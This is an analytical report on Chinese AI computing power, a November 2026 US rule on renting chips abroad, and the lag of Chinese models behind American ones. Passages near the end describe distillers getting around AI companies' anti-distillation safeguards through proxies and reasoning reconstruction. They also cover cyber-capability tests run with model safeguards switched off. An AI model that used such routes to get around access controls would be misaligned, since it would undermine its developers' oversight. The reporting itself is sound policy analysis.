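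Much of the overseas computing power linked to Chinese tenants is new. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data-centre tracking that sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas total that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies now rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, roughly as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. These rented chips are also much newer on average than the chips China is allowed to import.

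Published estimates of the rented share range from a fifth to more than a third. The next table reconciles them. The ChinaTalk totals for November follow from its shares and its figure of 1.2 million. The total in the last row assumes that the Institute for Progress counts a rented supply of about the same size.

| Estimate | Rented share | Total (million H100-equivalents) | Rented (million H100-equivalents) |
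|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | More than a third | 2.7 | More than 0.9 |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, all chips | About a fifth | About 6 | 1.2 |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, chips usable for frontier training | A third | About 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Nearly a quarter | About 4.5 to 5 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

Most of the disagreement is about how many chips China has in total. ChinaTalk's estimate of the share that is rented fell between April and November, even though the number of rented chips grew, because it adopted a new model with a much larger total.

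The totals are uncertain because no one outside China can count the chips directly. For its April figure, ChinaTalk added up shipments, reports of smuggling, domestic production and cloud rentals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a colleague's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based instead on how much computing power China's AI services and research would need. The two estimates agree, which is reassuring but weak evidence because the second involved a lot of guesswork.

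The share is higher for training the most advanced models, because that requires many chips in one place and rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than domestic ones. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Huawei has installed many of its newest chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, but Epoch AI puts the site's computing power at about 7 per cent of that of the largest American data centre, according to the Hindustan Times. The overall share of a fifth or a quarter is therefore the better guide to how many users China's AI companies can serve, and the share of a third is the better guide to what they can train.

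### Which chips trained the leading models?

Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 language models released from China between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. Some of these models came from joint ventures with foreign institutions, which could use chips abroad, but a clear majority of the rest were also trained on Western hardware.

The Wall Street Journal reports that in 2026 China's leading developers still relied on Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stage of training, and that many got access to it through data centres in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia.

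Evidence that Chinese developers have used Nvidia's Blackwell chips is recent. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress wrote that some Chinese developers might start to use Blackwell's short number formats in 2026, but that there was no evidence yet of anyone doing so at scale. In November 2026, ChinaTalk cited an analysis by former OpenAI employee Will DePue that found signs of Blackwell use in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Because Nvidia is not allowed to sell Blackwells to China, the developers would have had to rent or smuggle them.

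Such signs are indirect evidence, and some are weaker than others. The 4-bit experts in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, for example, do not prove that either developer trained on chips with 4-bit circuits, since software can also round weights to 4 bits on older chips. Chinese developers also borrow from one another's published designs, so similar features in six models are not six independent pieces of evidence. Even proof that a company used Blackwells would not show that it had smuggled them, since it could have rented them abroad.

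DeepSeek and Moonshot did not respond to the Wall Street Journal's requests for comment on its report, and Alibaba declined to comment.

The savings from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's design do not depend on which chips DeepSeek trained it on. But if DeepSeek used Blackwells, the model's quality shows how much a company can do with a limited number of very good chips, not how well software can replace good chips.

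DeepSeek's next model, V5, should be a better test. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the company is training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that success would show that Chinese chips can handle large-scale training of leading models. The strength of that evidence would depend on how much of the training takes place on Ascend, because a company could do the early training on Nvidia chips and move only the later, smaller stages to Huawei's.

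### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts renting advanced chips as well as buying them. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will give Chinese companies more computing power than the limit. A company registered elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China.

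The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, and the B300s would fill about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need about a year to do the computation used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company below the threshold can still run experiments and train small models, but it cannot compete at the frontier.

Operators cannot stay below the limit by spreading one customer's work across several sites. According to National Law Review, the limit also applies to linked data centres, which share computing resources or workloads, and to access through an intermediary. If a data centre's operator will not say who its customers are, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

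Chips already in transit when the rule took effect on 19 November could still travel under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. In *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that operators must hold a licence by then, not just have applied for one.

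Two other provisions deal with chips that might reach China through other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the shipment. The Bureau also made it harder for foreign factories to supply advanced chips to Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

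Bankers are already reconsidering a plan in response to the rule, according to the Hindustan Times. The plan would finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, to use in serving ByteDance. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis said in the same article that the rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". China's Ministry of Commerce called the rule an abuse of export controls.

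### Gaps and doubts about enforcement

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent chips there, though ChinaTalk expects the government to address this. It also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees.

The exemption for recommender systems could be large. It covers systems that rank, filter or suggest content but not systems that generate it. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one short-video company, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. Officials would have to verify how the chips are being used, because the same chips can do both jobs. McGuire, whose forecasts of Huawei's output proved roughly right, warned that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

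AnJie Broad also finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies separately, a data centre with ten unrelated Chinese customers could supply them with a total of about 7,600 H100s without a licence, ten times as many as if it applied to them together.

Access also depends heavily on how officials handle applications. The Bureau expects about 100 more applications a year and will judge them case by case. ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for the decision, so the government could approve most of them or hardly any without changing the rule.

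The legal basis is uncertain too. The Bureau had advised for years that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The Bureau now says that the 2023 rule already prohibited supplying Chinese companies in this way. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that earlier in 2026 the Bureau had told legitimate data-centre operators they could keep using their existing chips until further notice. Operators who relied on that advice would have a reasonable complaint if the Bureau punished them for past rentals.

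It is also unclear how keen the Bureau is to enforce the rule. In its announcement, the Bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. Enforcement was difficult even when the rules covered only physical chips. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a data-centre company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. This should make smuggling harder, but it cannot show who is using a chip remotely.

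In ChinaTalk's model of the rule's effect on China's computing power, about half of the spread in results came from uncertainty about the share of rented computing power that the rule stops. If the rule stopped all of it and nothing took its place, China would lose a third of the computing power it can use for frontier training, and the American lead in that measure would grow 1.5-fold. If it stopped half, the lead would grow 1.2-fold. Both figures leave out future growth. Before the rule, SemiAnalysis expected the overseas capacity leased by China's largest cloud companies to double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts.

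## Have models built under restriction fallen further behind?

A larger American lead in computing power does not necessarily produce an equally large lead in models. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap has stayed roughly the same even as the chips Chinese developers may legally buy have fallen much further behind Nvidia's newest, though reports from November 2026 suggest that it may now widen.

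### The lag from 2023 to late 2026

The lag usually means the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which has to be forecast.

The table collects published estimates of the backward-looking gap. Epoch AI calculated the average since 2023 and later compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, assessed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. NDTV reported the UK AI Security Institute's estimates for open-weight models, which anyone can download.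 McGuire gave the figure for Kimi K3 in a Council on Foreign Relations interview.

| Period | Chinese models | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | The best at each time | Many subjects | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Most of 2025 | Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science, abstract reasoning | About 8 |
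| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cybersecurity | About 6 |
| Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | General capability | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, much as Ho and colleagues did. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, which came out in April, so it was seven to eight months behind. The margin of error on its score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The lower figure matches an American model from January 2025 and the upper one an American model from July, so the true lag could be from about five to ten months, and any single comparison is less reliable than the long-run average.

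CAISI and the UK institute both tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro but disagree about whether the gap is widening. CAISI found that it was, and that V4-Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. V4-Pro did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report, though it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. The UK institute tested only cybersecurity and found a shrinking gap, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The Decoder points out that the Intelligence Index, a third measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis, showed a fairly steady gap, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda.

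Preference rankings make the gap look much smaller. On Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and a model's score rises when they choose its answer. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). Stanford University's AI Index therefore put the American lead at 2.7 per cent. That percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. On the scale such rankings normally use, a 39-point lead means that people choose the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. But many everyday questions are too easy to show which model is better at difficult work.

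Percentages on ordinary tests have a similar weakness when the leading models approach full marks. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in autumn 2026 that Chinese models trailed by about 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Inc. Russia. The estimate was based partly on LiveBench, a test on which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. However, only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

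The gap between models is wider on harder tests. In their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 produced no such attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished it in six or seven.

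Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to leading American models such as Claude Fable. The institutes' results contradict that claim for cybersecurity, the only area they cover. The institutes did not give a lag in months, so the six months in the table are McGuire's reading of their results.

By late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of this 18-point gap comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse, so the gap is weak evidence of a sudden decline. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months.

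The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the pace of American progress has doubled, as METR estimated for Anthropic, Chinese developers would have had to speed up considerably just to stay seven months behind.

### Is the lag shorter than the chip gap implies?

The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese counterparts. It calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The observed lead is about 6.5 months. The Institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones.

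80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this benefit to having four times as many chips. The comparison follows from the lag formula, in which delay is proportional to the logarithm of the gap, so a fourfold gap causes half the delay of a 16-fold one.

Some of the discrepancy may come from how researchers measure the lag. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. One ChinaTalk writer personally estimates that this adds two months, which would make the real lag about 8.5 months.

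The expected lag is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast the leader's effective computing power grows. The Institute's figure of 13 months corresponds to 12-fold growth a year, while the central estimate of Ho and colleagues implies 25-fold. The table shows how much of the discrepancy remains under different assumptions.

| Yearly growth of effective computing power | Lag expected from a 16-fold gap (months) | Left to explain if the real lag is 6.5 months | Left to explain if the real lag is 8.5 months |
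|---|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 13 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 25-fold | 10 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 144-fold | 7 | 0.5 | None |

The last row would apply only if the whole American industry had doubled its pace, and then only to the most recent models. But even 25-fold growth accounts for nearly half of the discrepancy. Distillation may still save several months, but the gap between 13 and 6.5 is poor evidence of how many.

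Among individual models, computing power and capability are only loosely linked. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which is also the ratio between the two companies' total computing power. By the same estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower.

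### What distillation contributes

American developers teach their newest models difficult skills mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most attempts fail, so the method uses a lot of computing power. It uses more than half of American developers' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that collects successful answers from a finished model can train on them and skip the failed attempts.

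DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent by training it on 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model. The Institute for Progress used such experiments to calibrate its estimate of 6.5 months. They are an unreliable basis for that estimate, because raising a weak model to a moderate level is easier than bringing a strong one close to the frontier.

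American companies have published figures on the scale of the copying. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) summarised an Anthropic report accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, mostly on programming. In September 2026, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months, 151 million of them from Alibaba. Toner notes that the American companies treated such copying as a breach of their terms of service.

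The figures come from a company that competes with the accused and has called for tighter controls. They also count messages and do not measure how much any model improved. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's architecture. Those changes are real, since Moonshot published them, but a company can both redesign its model and distil from another.

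*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese officials told American officials in July that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The article also describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows that Chinese companies and universities use American models' answers widely and fairly openly. Much of that work aims at small, cheap models for industry, so it reveals little about the flagship models.

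ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. He argued that copying could keep closing the gap but would rarely let a company overtake the leader. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher said that shortages of chips and good data had led some Chinese developers to distil from Claude to save time. ByteDance has little reason to exaggerate the value of a method it has given up, though it may also have wanted to avoid American sanctions.

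The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did worse in cybersecurity than in other areas. A student model can learn only from its teacher's outputs, and American companies put safeguards on their public models that block many requests for working attacks. The institutes had to switch these safeguards off for their tests.

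Since the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI's testers used to recover the hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 per cent.

If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by 6.5 months, losing it should eventually push the lag towards 13 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington likewise estimates that the lag could almost double. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk notes that resellers offer Claude through foreign proxies, and that researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. For programming, the visible code and actions are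 useful even without the reasoning, because developers can run the code to check it.

### Other reasons for the short lag

Chips rented abroad cannot account for the 6.5-month discrepancy, because the Institute for Progress already counts them in its 16-fold ratio. But they help explain why particular models perform so well. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, K3 is weak evidence that software can replace new chips.

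Chinese companies may also use their chips more efficiently. They have had strong reasons to, and DeepSeek's designs cut the cost of training several-fold. But according to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect developers with less computing power to find such methods faster than those with more. American companies can also adopt the methods that are published.

Followers can copy leading companies' advances without distilling their models. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, other companies produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training computation. Epoch AI still thinks such copying is probably not enough to close the gap. ChinaTalk adds that followers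 can buy the same collections of training tasks for far less a few months after the leading companies first buy them.

A shortage of chips also affects a whole industry more than it affects any one model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) uses this to explain why China could still produce competitive models under the controls. A company with a sixteenth of its rival's chips can put a larger share of them into one training run, but it then has fewer left to serve users or try ideas. Comparing only the best models would therefore miss much of the damage.

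### Training, serving users and experiments

DeepSeek has described the effect on training most directly. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, it acknowledged that the model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. The company planned to fix this with more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

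Tencent and Alibaba reported similar trouble in November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. He also said Alibaba was training its next Qwen models on chips it had designed, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* in The Straits Times. Both men were speaking to investors and had little reason to exaggerate such problems, although chip controls also give managers a convenient excuse for delays.

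The effect on users was visible earlier. In July 2025, a few days after releasing Kimi K2, Moonshot admitted that the service was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. That spring, American rules had cut off the H20, the chip best suited to serving models. Releasing the weights helped Moonshot and DeepSeek because cloud companies abroad could run the models on chips the developers could not buy.

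Companies that only build products on top of AI models have noticed little effect from the chip restrictions. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that few such companies train their own models, and that those training their own don't need top-end chips. A country can therefore fall behind in training frontier models while its businesses keep using AI much as before.

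Serving users and doing research compete for the same chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said there was at most a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He said that meeting existing demand took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its computing power to the next generation of research.

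Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI, also finds that researchers in China have less freedom to try new ideas. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian lists this among the reasons Chinese companies struggle to recruit from the United States, along with salaries about an eighth as high. The harm from abandoned experiments would show up late, as methods China failed to discover, and copying American methods would hide part of it.

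### Delays since November 2026

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that the new rule on rented chips could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One source said that better safeguards against distillation had already delayed it. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

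Moonshot has released a major model every six months, most recently K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally follow around January 2027. A person familiar with the company expects it around mid-2027 and said that the interval between models could stretch to 12 months or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot is looking to rent chips in Europe. It reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and, with less data available from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's as well.

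A six-month delay would add as much as six months to Moonshot's lag while American companies keep releasing models. China's lag would grow by less if another Chinese company, such as DeepSeek, took the lead in China. Moonshot could also use some of the delay to improve K4.

Losing distillation and losing rented chips should affect different stages of model development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the crackdown on distillation would have an effect sooner, in updates to existing models, because developers use other models' outputs mostly in the later stages of training. Limits on rented chips should do more harm to the long pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Both pressures arrived within a few months of each other, so GLM-5.5's delay cannot show which matters more.

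ChinaTalk forecasts that, by the end of 2028, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of frontier computing power by a little over a month. If that relationship holds across the whole range, stopping half of the rented computing power would delay them by more than five months, and stopping all of it by more than ten.

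The rule's effect depends on which data centres it covers, how many licences officials approve and how many customers evade it. The forecast leaves out the rule's tighter checks on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. Those checks could add to the delay.

These months don't add directly to the seven-month lag between models. If the rule stopped all rentals immediately, the American lead in frontier computing power would grow 1.5-fold. With effective computing power growing 12-fold a year, that equals only about two months of progress in models. The delay in computing power is longer because raw computing power grows more slowly, and because the forecast includes chips that Chinese companies would have rented by 2028. ChinaTalk also expects copying to keep the gap between models smaller than the gap in chips, but notes that a company needs many chips to serve even a copied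 model at scale.

Anthropic gives a much higher figure, arguing that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in the export controls and stopping distillation. The lower end is close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress calculates from computing power alone. At 12-fold yearly growth, a 24-month lead would require the gap in computing power to grow to about 144-fold, far more than the November rule could achieve. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

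Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but told VOA that the shift to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

### Evidence on military use

The American government introduced the controls to limit China's military use of AI, and a lag between commercial models is only indirect evidence of that use. China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack, according to Brookings. The Jamestown Foundation has found Chinese research papers on distilling models for military purposes. These papers show that researchers are interested and can do the work in a laboratory, but not that the armed forces have put such systems into service.

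IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that selling H200s to Chinese companies would also help prohibited military users, because the United States cannot feasibly control who uses the chips or what for. The argument is plausible, since the same chip can run a shopping assistant or analyse satellite images, but it does not document any military use.

Many military systems may need little computing power. A program that recognises vehicles from a drone must run on a small chip, and distillation can produce models that small. The armed forces can also download open-weight models such as K3, which the joint assessment found capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks without human help. A delay to the next flagship model would postpone more capable versions of these tools, but the armed forces would still have the current ones.

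None of this research shows how many advanced chips the Chinese military uses, which of its systems depend on them, or whether the controls have delayed any weapon. Much of that information is presumably secret.
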